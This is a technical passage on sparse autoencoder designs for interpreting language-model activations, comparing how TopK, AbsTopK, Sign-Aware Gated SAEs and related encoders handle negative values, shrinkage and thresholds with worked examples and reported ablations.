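How much is lost depends on how many features have a meaningful opposite. Zhu and colleagues give three reasons to think that many do, starting with word analogies. In some models that represent words as vectors, king − man + woman is close to queen. This shows that the step from "man" to "woman" is similar to the step from "king" to "queen". It doesn't show that gender is one signed feature, because at least three arrangements give the same result.

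| Arrangement | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signed feature g | person + g | person − g | ruler + g | ruler − g |
| One one-sided feature f | person | person + f | ruler | ruler + f |
| Two separate features m and w | person + m | person + w | ruler + m | ruler + w |

In every row, king − man + woman equals queen, but only the first row requires a signed latent. In the last row, m and w could even be perpendicular. Neutral words would distinguish the rows better than the analogy does. "Ruler" should lie halfway between "king" and "queen" in the first row, at "king" in the second, and usually off the line between them in the third.

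Difference-in-means vectors have a similar weakness. To compute one, a researcher averages the activations for examples with some property and for examples without it, then subtracts one average from the other. Zhu and colleagues describe the result as a bidirectional axis defined by positive and negative examples, but the method returns a vector for any two groups. Comparing DNA sequences with ordinary prose would also give one, and its negative end would represent the absence of DNA. Such vectors can steer a model, which suggests that single directions matter, but this does not show whether both ends of a direction have their own meaning.

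Their third reason is the linear representation hypothesis, which they take from a 2023 paper by Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch. Under this hypothesis, an activation vector is a weighted sum of concept directions plus a remainder, and the weights can be positive or negative. The identity at the start of this section allows any such sum to be rewritten with non-negative weights and up to twice as many directions, so the formula alone does not show whether concepts have negative weights.

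The "king" or "queen" example that accompanies the hypothesis is stronger. In a typical language model, each possible next token has an output vector, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the final activation, after a rescaling step. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" is therefore the dot product of the rescaled activation with the difference between their vectors, a signed quantity whose sign determines which word is likelier. It is also nonzero on almost every input, including a DNA sequence, where neither word is plausible and the sign doesn't matter. A sparse latent would have to be zero on such inputs and take both signs on sentences about monarchs. The example makes a feature of this kind plausible, and the latent for "man" and "woman" that Zhu and colleagues found is evidence that one exists, but neither shows what share of features are like it.

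### Opposed pairs in toy models and in trained SAEs

A more direct approach would be to count pairs of near-opposite decoder directions in trained non-negative SAEs. Nelson and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues as finding that such pairs are common. However, in the October 2025 version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues' passage on this fragmentation only derives what an SAE has to do if a concept is two-sided. It doesn't measure how often trained SAEs do this.

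Measurements by Nelson and colleagues put a rough limit on the number of exactly opposite pairs of latents in one case. They trained a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents and k = 40 on Pythia-160M, a small language model with 768-dimensional activations. To see how far the dictionary was from the restricted isometry property, they took the 80 latents with the largest absolute scores on an input. Their measure equals the sum of the squared cosine similarities between different latents, divided by 80. It averaged 0.183, so the sum averaged about 14.6. An exactly opposite pair adds 2 to the sum, because it counts once in each order, so the 80 latents can contain at most about seven such pairs on average.

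The true number is probably lower. Random directions in 768 dimensions would give a value of about 0.10, and if the other latents overlap that much, the measured value allows for only about three exact pairs. Similar directions also raise the measure as much as opposite ones do. The AbsTopK SAE that they trained on the same model, which does not need opposed pairs, had the same value of 0.183. This is weak evidence that opposed pairs were uncommon among the strongest latents of that SAE. Little can be inferred from it about much wider SAEs, which have more latents available for second directions, and the measure would miss a pair if one of the two scored too low to make the top 80.

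Even a full count of opposite pairs of SAE directions would be hard to interpret. If language models store unrelated features as antipodal pairs, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did, an SAE that learns two opposite directions has correctly found two features rather than split one axis in two.

Wieciech and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic pairs of this kind, with opposite directions in a plane. When one pair was active at a time and its two features never occurred together, the non-negative SAE learned one direction per feature and the signed SAE learned one per pair. With 16 pairs and two or more active at once, fewer than 5% of the pairs still had a single signed latent that reliably tracked both features. Sixteen axes in a plane are only about 11 degrees apart on average, which is much more crowded than a language model's space, so this failure may not carry over to language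 models. The success with one active pair does not carry over either, and the synthetic features had no meanings that could have been opposites.

Wieciech and colleagues tested whether near-opposite latents in trained SAEs have related meanings. They took 30 such pairs from their non-negative Gated SAEs and gave two language models unlabelled text on which each latent fired. The models described each latent, then classified the relation between the two. They rated 63% of the pairs as unrelated, compared with 65% for latents paired at random. If sign splitting were the usual source of near-opposite directions, the first figure should have been much lower. The sample was small, though, and the models were not very sensitive. When both sets of text came from the same side of the same latent, they classified them as related only 75% of the time.

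## Which activation functions keep the negative side?

Without the non-negativity constraint, an SAE needs another rule to set most activations to zero. The available rules differ in how they choose the active latents and what values those latents get.

Suppose five latents have the pre-activations (2.1, −3.0, 0.4, −0.2, 1.5). Every threshold is 1, and the designs with a fixed number of active latents use k = 2. We also assume for now that the decoder directions are perpendicular unit vectors, that the encoder rows equal them, and that the centred input is a linear combination of them. The squared error is then the sum of the squared differences between the pre-activations and the activations.

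| Activation function | Activations | Active latents | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.1, 0, 0.4, 0, 1.5 | 3 | 9.04 |
| JumpReLU | 2.1, 0, 0, 0, 1.5 | 2 | 9.20 |
| TopK | 2.1, 0, 0, 0, 1.5 | 2 | 9.20 |
| Signed soft threshold | 1.1, −2.0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 3 | 3.20 |
| AbsTopK | 2.1, −3.0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2.45 |
| Two-sided JumpReLU | 2.1, −3.0, 0, 0, 1.5 | 3 | 0.20 |

Discarding the −3.0 adds 9 to the error in each of the first three rows. The example favours signed designs because its largest score by magnitude happens to be negative. If the second score were −0.3, TopK and AbsTopK would give the same output.

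### Signed soft thresholding

Soft thresholding, the rule that follows from a two-sided L1 penalty, turns −3.0 into −2.0 and 0.4 into 0 when the threshold λ is 1. Scores between −λ and λ fall in a dead zone, where the activation is zero. Outside the dead zone the function has a slope of 1, so a latent can learn from an input that gives it a strongly negative score, which a ReLU latent cannot do.

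The drawback is shrinkage. Every active latent shrinks by λ in magnitude, whatever its size, so in the example −3.0 loses a third of its magnitude and 1.5 loses two thirds. Rescaling the output can't undo this, because a factor of 3 would restore the 0.5 to 1.5 but turn the −2.0 into −6.0.

In the training objective that Zhu and colleagues derive from sparse coding, λ is both the threshold in the activation function and the weight of the L1 penalty. They note that the two can have separate values in practice. Lowering the threshold alone would not remove all of the shrinkage, because the penalty also pulls activations toward zero.

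Wieciech and colleagues included a signed soft-threshold SAE in their synthetic test, with 128 latents for 128 signed axes. It recovered both signs, but its estimates were about a fifth too small. The factor that best scaled them to the true coefficients was 1.24 for positive values and 1.26 for negative ones. Given how the experiment generated its coefficients, subtracting about 0.3 from the size of each one would produce both factors, so the error looks like ordinary soft-threshold shrinkage. A weaker sparsity penalty reduced the shrinkage but let more latents fire, while a slightly stronger one left many axes almost inactive. Wieciech and colleagues did not include this design in their language-model comparisons.

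### AbsTopK

AbsTopK avoids shrinkage by leaving the selected scores unchanged. If z is the vector of pre-activations, the activation of latent i is

a_i = z_i if |z_i| is among the k largest absolute values, and 0 otherwise

In the example, the absolute values in descending order are 3.0, 2.1, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.2. AbsTopK keeps the two largest with their original signs, so the decoder adds 2.1 units of the first direction and subtracts 3.0 units of the second. Zhu and colleagues call this magnitude-based sparsification, in contrast to the "positive-only sparsification" of ordinary SAEs.

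Training minimises the average of

½‖x − (W_dec a + b_dec)‖², where a = AbsTopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

As in TopK, the loss has no sparsity penalty, so it doesn't pull the active values toward zero. The encoder doesn't subtract the decoder bias from the input first, but it can still compute the same functions, because subtracting a constant vector only changes each score by a constant, which the encoder bias can supply.

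AbsTopK's choice of latents has no useful gradient, so the version that Wieciech and colleagues implemented treats the choice as fixed during training and computes gradients only through the values of the chosen latents. A chosen latent has a slope of 1 whether its score is positive or negative. An unchosen latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, as in TopK, so latents can still die.

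Because k is fixed, every negative score that AbsTopK keeps displaces a positive one that TopK would have kept. In the example, it drops the 1.5, which is worthwhile only if the −3.0 carries information about the input rather than interference. AbsTopK also keeps k scores on every input, however weak they are. If an input gave the five latents scores of 0.1, −0.3, 0.05, −0.2 and 0, AbsTopK would keep −0.3 and −0.2, although a design with a threshold would probably discard all five as noise.

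The choice of which side of an AbsTopK latent is positive is arbitrary. Reversing the signs of the latent's encoder row, encoder bias and decoder direction reverses the sign of its activation on every input and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. In the latent that responds to "man" and "woman", "man" is positive only by an accident of training. Nelson and colleagues therefore match latents up to a change of sign when they compare two trained SAEs. A ReLU latent can't be reversed in this way, because it outputs zero for every negative pre-activation.

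Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK SAEs on four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

### The Sign-Aware Gated SAE

Zhu and colleagues point out that JumpReLU could also have a threshold on each side of zero. They left this to future work because they considered AbsTopK the most direct way to test whether signed activations help. With a two-sided JumpReLU, the number of active latents depends on the input. With thresholds at ±1, it keeps three scores in the first example and none of the weak scores in the second.

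Wieciech and colleagues built an activation function with a two-sided jump, called Bi-Jump-ReLU. To their knowledge, no earlier SAE had one, although similar functions exist elsewhere, including in 2003 research on threshold-linear networks. JumpReLU uses the same number to determine whether a latent fires and how strongly. Bi-Jump-ReLU determines these separately, as Gated SAEs do, and the resulting design is called the Sign-Aware Gated SAE.

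For each latent i, the encoder first computes the dot product of the decoder direction d_i with the centred input:

t_i = d_i · (x − b_dec)

Both decisions use this shared projection. The gate, which determines whether the latent fires, rescales and shifts it:

π_i = α_i t_i + β_i

where training learns the scale α_i, which is always positive, and the shift β_i. The latent fires on the positive side if π_i is above a learned threshold δ_i⁺ and on the negative side if π_i is below −δ_i⁻. Anything between is in the dead zone.

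A separate calculation sets the activation:

- on the positive side, a_i = ReLU(g_i⁺ t_i + m_i)
- on the negative side, a_i = −ReLU(−g_i⁻ t_i + m_i)
- in the dead zone, a_i = 0

The gains g_i⁺ and g_i⁻ are learned positive numbers, and m_i is a learned offset that both sides share. The ReLUs here keep the negative side, but they prevent a latent that fires on that side from getting a positive activation. This could otherwise happen if the shift β_i made π_i negative while t_i was positive.

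Let t be the example vector, with α = 1, β = 0, thresholds and gains all at 1, and no offset. The first, second and fifth latents fire, with activations of 2.1, −3.0 and 1.5, the same as for a two-sided JumpReLU. With gains of 1.2 and an offset of −0.1, the same three latents fire, with activations of 2.42, −3.5 and 1.7. Training can therefore correct the size of an activation without changing when the latent fires.

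A latent can't move directly from positive to negative as the input changes gradually, because π_i has to cross the dead zone. The latent's activation jumps at the edges of that zone. Wieciech and colleagues found that, on language-model activations, the median jump was 0.19 to 0.66 times a latent's typical nonzero activation, depending on the model and the location.

### Training the gate

The loss of the Sign-Aware Gated SAE has three terms. The main one is the squared error of the reconstruction from the activations a_i. The second is a sparsity penalty on the gate, weighted by λ:

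Ω(π_i) = ReLU(π_i − δ_i⁺) + ReLU(−π_i − δ_i⁻)

This two-sided hinge penalty is zero in the dead zone and grows with the distance beyond either threshold. In the example it is 1.1 + 2.0 + 0.5 = 3.6. It applies to the gate scores, not the activations, so a latent can have a large activation without directly increasing the penalty.

The third term is an auxiliary loss, the squared error of a second reconstruction in which each latent has the value

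ReLU(π_i − δ_i⁺) − ReLU(−π_i − δ_i⁻)

In the example these values are 1.1, −2.0, 0, 0 and 0.5, the same as the output of signed soft thresholding. The auxiliary loss in effect trains a soft-threshold SAE inside the larger one. The inner SAE's reconstruction is affected by shrinkage, and its squared error in the example is 3.20, compared with 0.20 for the main reconstruction. But the inner SAE's values are used only to train the gate and aren't included in the larger SAE's output.

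The gate needs this extra training signal because its decision is all or nothing. A tiny change in β_i or a threshold usually changes no decision, so the main squared error has zero gradient with respect to the gate's parameters. The soft-threshold values change smoothly outside the dead zone. When the penalty pushes a useful latent toward the dead zone, the auxiliary error rises, and its gradient opposes the penalty.

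Wieciech and colleagues also stop some of the gradients, so training treats certain quantities as constants in one part of the calculation even though they change elsewhere. The gate does this with the projection t_i, and the auxiliary reconstruction does it with the decoder directions and decoder bias. The penalty and the auxiliary loss can then adjust only the gate's scale, shift and thresholds, while the main reconstruction error trains the directions, gains and offsets. Without this separation, the penalty could shrink the scores by turning decoder directions away from the data, and the auxiliary loss could fit the directions to shrunken values.

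### What happens without each part

Wieciech and colleagues ran ablations that removed or replaced one part of the design at a time, and removing the auxiliary loss had by far the largest effect. They used the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-1B, with 32,768 latents. Without the auxiliary loss, about two latents fired per token at every penalty strength they tried, 98% of latents were dead, and loss recovered was 0.27. The complete design had 0.8% dead latents and a loss recovered of 0.785 with 64 active latents. The two loss recovered values aren't directly comparable, since any SAE would do badly with only two active latents, but the version without the auxiliary loss could not be trained to use more.

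That result fits the gradient argument. Without the auxiliary loss, only the penalty gives the gate's parameters a useful gradient, and it always pushes the gate towards closing. The exact weight of the auxiliary loss matters little. In a second set of runs with half as many latents, weights of 0.3, 1 and 3 gave nearly the same reconstruction quality at equal L0, while a weight of 0 caused the same collapse.

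The evidence for the two-sided gate is less direct. Wieciech and colleagues say their ablations show it is essential, but no variant removes only the negative side of the gate. The closest comparison is an ordinary Gated SAE, which has the same kind of projection and gate but no negative side. Its R² was 0.711, against 0.741 with the two-sided gate, and 74% of its latents were dead. The negative side probably prevents many dead latents at this location, but the ordinary Gated SAE still reconstructs well without it, so the comparison is little evidence that the negative side is essential.

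Another variant replaced the gate with AbsTopK's rule, which chooses the latents with the k largest values of |t_i|, and kept the separate calculation of activations. This hybrid had an R² of 0.724 and 41% dead latents, both worse than the complete design. It reconstructed better than AbsTopK, which had an R² of 0.666 but no dead latents. AbsTopK also has its own encoder matrix, whereas the hybrid uses the shared projection, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

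Separate gains for the two signs were unnecessary, since making them equal changed R² by only 0.0015. Wieciech and colleagues now recommend a version with equal gains and a single threshold distance for both sides. This version can represent the same gate decisions because the shift β_i can move the dead zone.

None of the ablations removes the stopped gradients, so the case for them rests on the argument about what each loss term should train. The hinge penalty is easier to justify, because without it nothing in the loss would reward a latent for staying at zero.

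The shared projection roughly halves the number of parameters. An AbsTopK SAE with a separate encoder has two parameters per latent for each input dimension, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. With 16,384 latents and 2,048 dimensions, that is about 67 million. The Sign-Aware Gated SAE has one parameter per latent for each input dimension, plus seven others per latent, or about 34 million in total. Each training step takes more compute than in an SAE without a gate, because the auxiliary reconstruction requires a second pass through the decoder.

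Wieciech and colleagues describe their design as free of shrinkage. This is nearly right on the synthetic data, where the scaling factors were 1.04 for positive values and 1.06 for negative ones. On language-model activations, however, the median factors were about 2 to 3, compared with about 1 for AbsTopK, so the design's activations are too small by this measure. Wieciech and colleagues attribute the higher factors to the way the gate selects latents, not to the penalty, and say that AbsTopK's factor follows mechanically from its lack of a learned dead zone. Their description therefore fits the loss function but not the trained SAE on real activations.

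### Encoders that take several steps

All the designs so far compute each latent's score once, regardless of which other latents are active. This works in the example because the directions are perpendicular. Suppose instead that the first two directions have a dot product of −0.6, while all other pairs remain perpendicular and the pre-activations stay the same.

Subtracting 3.0 units of the second direction now also moves the reconstruction along the first, by −3.0 × −0.6 = 1.8. Most of the first latent's score of 2.1 is therefore interference from the second. AbsTopK keeps both latents at full strength and so counts the overlap twice. Its squared error is 5.74, worse than the 4.93 of TopK, which ignores the second latent altogether. Choosing the k largest absolute values is the best choice only when the directions are perpendicular. (A trained encoder can reduce the problem by making its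 rows differ from the decoder directions.)

Nelson and colleagues address this with an encoder that revises its scores several times. It starts with all activations at zero and repeats

a⁽ⁱ⁾ = AbsTopK(S a⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + W_enc(x − b))

where S is a learned matrix that adjusts each latent's score according to which other latents are active. The form comes from a 2010 paper by Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun, who imitated an iterative algorithm based on soft thresholding. In the classical algorithm, with steps of size one and directions of length one, S has zeros on its diagonal, and every other entry is the negative of the dot product between two directions. With that S and k = 2, the example proceeds as follows.

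| Step | Scores | Scores kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1, −3.0, 0.4, −0.2, 1.5 | 2.1 and −3.0 |
| 2 | 0.3, −1.74, 0.4, −0.2, 1.5 | −1.74 and 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.06, −3.0, 0.4, −0.2, 1.5 | −3.0 and 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.3, −3.0, 0.4, −0.2, 1.5 | −3.0 and 1.5 |

The first latent drops out once the encoder has accounted for the overlap, and the fifth takes its place. The squared error falls to 0.34, and further steps change nothing. With TopK instead of AbsTopK, the same procedure would keep 2.1 and 1.5 at every step. The second latent could never fire or correct the first one's score unless the dictionary also contained the opposite direction.

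Nelson and colleagues use five steps and report similar results with three to ten. They describe S as the only additional parameter, but it has an entry for each pair of latents. In their SAE with 4,096 latents, S has about 16.8 million entries, compared with 6.3 million in the encoder and decoder matrices together. With 32,768 latents, it would have over a billion. A larger SAE would probably need a form of S with fewer parameters.

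The multi-step encoder reconstructed activations from Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, an image model, better than the single-step encoder did. Both encoders used a penalty on overlap between directions that tend to be active together. The experiment didn't include a multi-step encoder with ordinary TopK, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on keeping the sign.

Matching pursuit is another way to account for overlap. Mallat and Zhang's 1993 algorithm adds one direction at a time, and *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) turns it into an SAE called MP-SAE. At each step, MP-SAE selects the direction that best aligns with the residual, the part of the input not yet reconstructed. It projects the residual onto that direction to get the latent's activation, then subtracts the projection from the residual. The new residual is perpendicular to the direction just selected.

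If "best aligned" means the largest dot product in absolute value, as in the 1993 algorithm, the example takes two steps. Step 1 selects latent 2, with an activation of −3.0, and leaves a residual whose dot products with the five directions are 0.3, 0, 0.4, −0.2 and 1.5. Step 2 selects latent 5, with an activation of 1.5. This produces the same code as the multi-step encoder, without the matrix S. If only positive dot products count, the method selects latent 1 and then latent 5, as TopK does. An SAE that works step by step is therefore signed only if its selection rule also ignores the sign.

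Matching pursuit needs a separate round for each active latent, so an SAE with 64 active latents takes 64 rounds per input. Bricken and colleagues' worry about encoders that are "too strong" also applies to both methods, because a single MLP layer doesn't update its activations over five or 64 rounds.

| Design | What decides which latents fire | Do active values shrink? | Is the sign kept? | Added parameters |
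|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | The k largest scores | No | No | None |
| Signed soft threshold | A threshold on each side of zero | Yes, by the threshold | Yes | None if the threshold is fixed |
| AbsTopK | The k largest absolute scores | No | Yes | None |
| Two-sided JumpReLU | A threshold on each side of zero | No | Yes | One or two per latent if the thresholds are learned |
| Sign-Aware Gated SAE | A separate gate with a dead zone | Not directly from the penalty | Yes | Three per latent compared with a Gated SAE, or one in the recommended version |
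| Multi-step AbsTopK | The k largest absolute scores after several revisions | No | Yes | One for each ordered pair of latents |
| Matching pursuit | Best alignment with the residual, one latent at a time | No | Only if alignment ignores sign | None |

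## How do biases and thresholds decide what counts as negative?

A pre-activation is negative only relative to a zero point, which an SAE learns during training. Suppose a feature has the value 1 on 80% of tokens and 0 on the rest. It is never negative, but its mean is 0.8, so if the SAE first subtracts the mean activation vector, the feature's presence becomes +0.2 and its absence becomes −0.8. The larger signal is now the negative one, and it indicates only that a common feature is absent.

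After centring, a feature that equals 1 on a fraction p of tokens and 0 on the rest has the value 1 − p when present and −p when absent. Presence contributes p(1 − p)² to the feature's variance and absence contributes (1 − p)p². The total is p(1 − p), so the share that comes from absence is p. An SAE that discards the negative side therefore loses 1% of the variance of a feature that occurs on 1% of tokens, and 80% of the variance of one that occurs on 80%. Centring matters little for rare features such as Arabic script but a great deal for features that are present most of the time.

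### The decoder bias sets the origin

Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the decoder bias as a centring term. Each activation is thus a displacement along one decoder direction, with the decoder bias as the origin, and moving the bias changes which displacements the SAE needs. For the feature above, with direction d, three positions of the origin give these results:

| Decoder bias along d | Feature present | Feature absent | Non-negative latents needed for an exact copy | Average number active | Average L1 |
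|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 | One, along d | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8, the mean | +0.2 | −0.8 | Two, along d and −d | 1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | One, along −d | 0.2 | 0.2 |

This feature is two-sided only because of the mean. A signed latent could replace the pair in the middle row, with positive activations when the concept is present and negative ones when it is absent. That latent would represent a single concept, not two opposite or unrelated ones.

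The last row is the sparsest because its origin is the feature's most common value. The decoder bias is trained, so training can produce this origin, along with a latent that fires when the feature is missing. Zero on this latent means that the common feature is present. Nelson and colleagues remark that zero in TopK SAEs clearly represents the absence of a concept, which is right for most latents but not for this one.

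Where the origin starts also matters. Nelson and colleagues follow Gao and colleagues' training recipe and initialise the decoder bias at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest average distance to the activation vectors. In one dimension this is the ordinary median, which is 1 for the example feature. But when many independent features contribute to the activations, most vectors are about equally far from the centre, so the geometric median is close to the mean. The example feature would therefore probably start training near the middle row.

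An encoder bias could replace the subtraction of the decoder bias from the input, but sharing one vector keeps the encoder and decoder consistent during training, because any change to the decoder bias also shifts the latents' pre-activations. The subtraction also places the encoder's origin at the decoder bias, so an input equal to the decoder bias produces pre-activations equal to the encoder biases. If none of those is positive, no ReLU latent fires, and the decoder outputs only its bias, which matches the input exactly.

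In the TopK SAEs of Nelson and colleagues, latents have no encoder biases of their own, so only the shared vector sets their zero points. Because it has 768 entries for 4,096 latents, it can't set each latent's zero point independently.

An encoder bias cannot correct for a badly placed decoder bias, however. With the origin at the mean, an encoder bias of +0.8 would turn the scores of +0.2 and −0.8 back into the feature's original values of 1 and 0. But the decoder would then add these to the mean of 0.8 and output 1.8 and 0.8. This error occurs because the encoder bias changes the score without changing the correct coefficient, which depends on the decoder bias.

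### Keeping a signed value with an offset

Together, the encoder and decoder biases can pass a signed value through an ordinary ReLU. Suppose a feature takes the values a = −2, 0 and +2 along d. An encoder that computes ReLU(a + 3) turns these into 1, 3 and 5, and a decoder bias containing −3d restores them to −2d, 0 and +2d. If the encoder subtracts the decoder bias from the input, that subtraction supplies the +3, and the encoder bias can stay at zero. In effect, the SAE has moved the origin below all the feature's values, so the ReLU doesn't clip any of them.

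This makes the representation less sparse, because the latent is now active on every token, including those where the feature is zero. Suppose the feature is nonzero on 5% of tokens and positive on half of those. The average sparsity of the three ways to represent it exactly is as follows.

| Representation | Latents | Average number active | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signed latent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
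| Two non-negative latents with opposite directions | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| One non-negative latent with an offset of 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

An SAE with an L1 penalty would usually achieve a lower loss by splitting the axis between two latents. Even if only one latent is available, dropping the negative side may give a lower loss than using an offset. Dropping it adds 0.025 × 2² = 0.1 to the average squared error. The smallest offset that keeps every value at zero or above is 2, which raises the average L1 from 0.05 to 2. Ignoring shrinkage, the offset gives a lower loss only if the penalty coefficient λ is below 0.1/1.95, or about 0.05.

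TopK has no L1 penalty, but the offset latent would take one of the k places on almost every input. TopK could also drop the latent when it is needed most. When a = −2, the latent's score is only 1, so TopK drops it if k other latents score higher. The reconstruction then keeps the uncorrected −3d from the decoder bias.

The offset makes more sense for an axis that is nonzero on nearly every token, since a signed latent would also be active on nearly every token. An SAE can have a few such latents, but it would no longer be sparse if it stored thousands of sparse signed features this way.

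### One bias with two jobs

Most latents need a negative encoder bias, which filters out weak scores. With a bias of −1, a ReLU latent outputs 0 for a score of 0.5, which may well be interference, and 2 for a score of 3. The bias removes the weak score, as intended, but also lowers every active value by 1.

Rescaling can't undo the shift, just as it can't for soft thresholding. Glen Taggart pointed out in *ProLU* (2024) that a latent with a nonzero encoder bias reconstructs its feature's magnitude perfectly at only one point. For example, making the encoder row 1.5 times as long changes the output to ReLU(1.5t − 1), where t is the score before the bias. This is correct at t = 2 but turns 1.2 into 0.8 and 4 into 5. If a feature's strength varies widely, most of its activations will be wrong.

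The L1 penalty causes a similar shift, the shrinkage described earlier, which researchers also call feature suppression. For a single feature without interference, the calculation is the same as for the shifted ReLU, except that the shift is λ/2 because the standard loss doesn't halve the squared error. The feature's frequency doesn't affect the shift in this simple case, because it multiplies the squared error and the penalty equally. A bias of −λ/2 produces exactly this shift. Strong scores then come out too small, rather than too large as with the longer encoder row. In both cases, a ReLU latent that filters out weak scores with its bias gets the size of most others wrong.

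Three designs separate the two jobs. In Taggart's ProLU, the bias b determines whether the latent fires but does not change its value:

a = t if t > 0 and t + b > 0, and 0 otherwise

JumpReLU uses a threshold θ instead, and keeps a pre-activation z unchanged if z > θ.

Gated SAEs give each latent two biases. The latent fires if t + b_gate > 0, and its activation is then ReLU(eʳt + b_mag), where r is a learned scale. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that this is JumpReLU in another form. Let m = eʳt + b_mag be the quantity inside the ReLU. Multiplying the gate condition by eʳ, which is always positive, gives eʳt > −eʳb_gate. Adding b_mag to both sides gives

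m > b_mag − eʳb_gate

The right-hand side is the threshold θ. When r = 0 and b_mag = 0, θ equals −b_gate, and the gated latent behaves like ProLU.

| Latent | t = −3 | t = 0.5 | t = 1.2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, bias −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
| ProLU, bias −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 3 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Gated, gate bias −1, magnitude bias 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Two-sided JumpReLU, thresholds ±1 | −3 | 0 | 1.2 | 3 |

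The three designs fix shrinkage, but like the ReLU, they replace negative values such as −3 with zero. Only the two-sided threshold in the last row keeps the −3.

ProLU also rules out the offset construction. A positive bias has no effect in ProLU, because the condition t > 0 still applies. Taggart tried a hybrid that allowed offsets again by using ProLU for latents with negative biases and an ordinary ReLU for those with positive biases. He recalled in a comment that it made no notable difference, and he estimated from memory that 80 to 99% of the biases were negative. This informal evidence suggests that trained SAEs make little use of positive offsets.

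### Does repairing shrinkage explain the improvement?

Taggart trained SAEs on activations from layer 6 of GPT-2, in three sets of runs totalling 108. At a given L0, the ProLU SAEs preserved more of GPT-2's predictive performance than ReLU SAEs trained with either an L1 penalty or a square-root version of it. The bias in ProLU acts only as a threshold, so it has no useful gradient, and he had to invent two substitutes. One copied the ReLU's gradient, and the other came from a straight-through estimator, a common substitute for the missing gradient of a step function. Before checking, he had predicted that ProLU SAEs would do no better on the squared error and L1 penalty, which training minimises. He was unsure why ProLU preserved more performance, but afterwards suggested that the gains might come less from correct magnitudes than from the invented gradients, which happened to point towards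 fewer active latents.

To isolate the effect of shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a trained ReLU SAE for the MLP neurons of a one-layer model, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent's active values. This removed the shrinkage but recovered only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage, so most of that advantage must come from better directions. Preventing the penalty from distorting the magnitudes apparently also reduces how much it distorts the directions.

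Another ablation of Gated SAEs removed the scale r, so that a latent's gate and magnitude could differ only in their biases. Performance dropped only slightly, so two separate biases are enough for most of the improvement, as long as the loss trains them separately. At many of the sites tested in larger models, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs to reach the same loss recovered.

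It is less clear that the change made latents more monosemantic. Raters scored 342 latents from Gated and ReLU SAEs as uninterpretable (0), possibly interpretable (1) or interpretable (2), usually without knowing which SAE a latent came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26), but a separate test did not find the difference significant (p = 0.06). The raters mainly judged each latent by its strongest activations, where a shift in magnitude should matter least.

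### Two thresholds or one?

A signed latent has a dead zone between its two thresholds, and it may seem that the two sides need separate distances from zero. In the Sign-Aware Gated SAE, a latent fires on the positive side if its gate score π = αt + β exceeds δ⁺ and on the negative side if π is below −δ⁻. Wieciech and colleagues prove that one threshold distance does the same work. Define

θ = (δ⁺ + δ⁻)/2 and β′ = β − (δ⁺ − δ⁻)/2

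and let π′ = αt + β′ be the gate score with the new shift. Then

π′ − θ = π − (δ⁺ − δ⁻)/2 − (δ⁺ + δ⁻)/2 = π − δ⁺

−π′ − θ = −π + (δ⁺ − δ⁻)/2 − (δ⁺ + δ⁻)/2 = −π − δ⁻

The first line is positive exactly when the latent fires on the positive side, and the second exactly when it fires on the negative side, so the change doesn't affect whether the latent fires or on which side. The sparsity penalty and the auxiliary reconstruction also stay the same, because they depend on the gate only through these two expressions. The activation's size is a function of t, which the change doesn't affect.

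For example, if β = 0, δ⁺ = 1 and δ⁻ = 3, the dead zone runs from −3 to 1. The tied version has θ = 2 and β′ = 1. Its dead zone runs from −2 to 2, but every score is 1 higher, so the same inputs fall inside it. A gate score of −0.5 becomes +0.5, and the latent stays inactive either way. The sign of a gate score inside the dead zone is therefore a matter of convention. A score counts as negative only if it is below the lower edge, which is set by training.

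Wieciech and colleagues report that in trained models, the median width of the dead zone was 6.7 to 11.7 standard deviations of the gate score, depending on the model and location. On average, a latent's gate score came within 0.05 standard deviations of an edge of the zone on fewer than 0.07% of tokens. A slightly negative score, like the −0.01 in the first worked example, would normally be deep inside the zone.

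The proof shows that the two versions can represent the same functions, but not that training finds equally good ones. Wieciech and colleagues tested whether it does on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-1B, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64.

| Version | R² | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds and separate gains | 0.7169 | 3 |
| One threshold distance and equal gains | 0.7193 | 3 |
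| One threshold distance only | 0.7165 | 1 |
| Equal gains only | 0.7193 | 1 |

The fully tied version did slightly better than the untied one (0.7193 against 0.7169). The single runs suggest the improvement came from the equal gains, since tying the thresholds alone changed almost nothing. This is the expected result, given the proof.

The thresholds' initial distance from zero matters more than whether they are tied. In Wieciech and colleagues' main runs, at the same location but with 32,768 latents, the thresholds started 0.1 from zero and 0.8% of latents ended up dead. Starting them 0.001 from zero left 27% dead and lowered R² from 0.741 to 0.715. Starting them 1.0 from zero left 7.8% dead and raised R² slightly, to 0.744.

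Learned thresholds can also destabilise training. On the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B, Wieciech and colleagues kept the thresholds fixed for the first 80,000 steps. Reconstruction then collapsed in 17 of 24 full-width runs, usually within about ten steps of the thresholds starting to change. Twelve further runs with different fixed periods and auxiliary weights all collapsed. No runs collapsed when training also reset the thresholds whenever it reinitialised a dead latent. Wieciech and colleagues recommend a small starting threshold for that setup, but advise 0.1 to 1.0 based on the Pythia-1B results, so there seems to be no single best value.

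### Setting the bias by how often a latent fires

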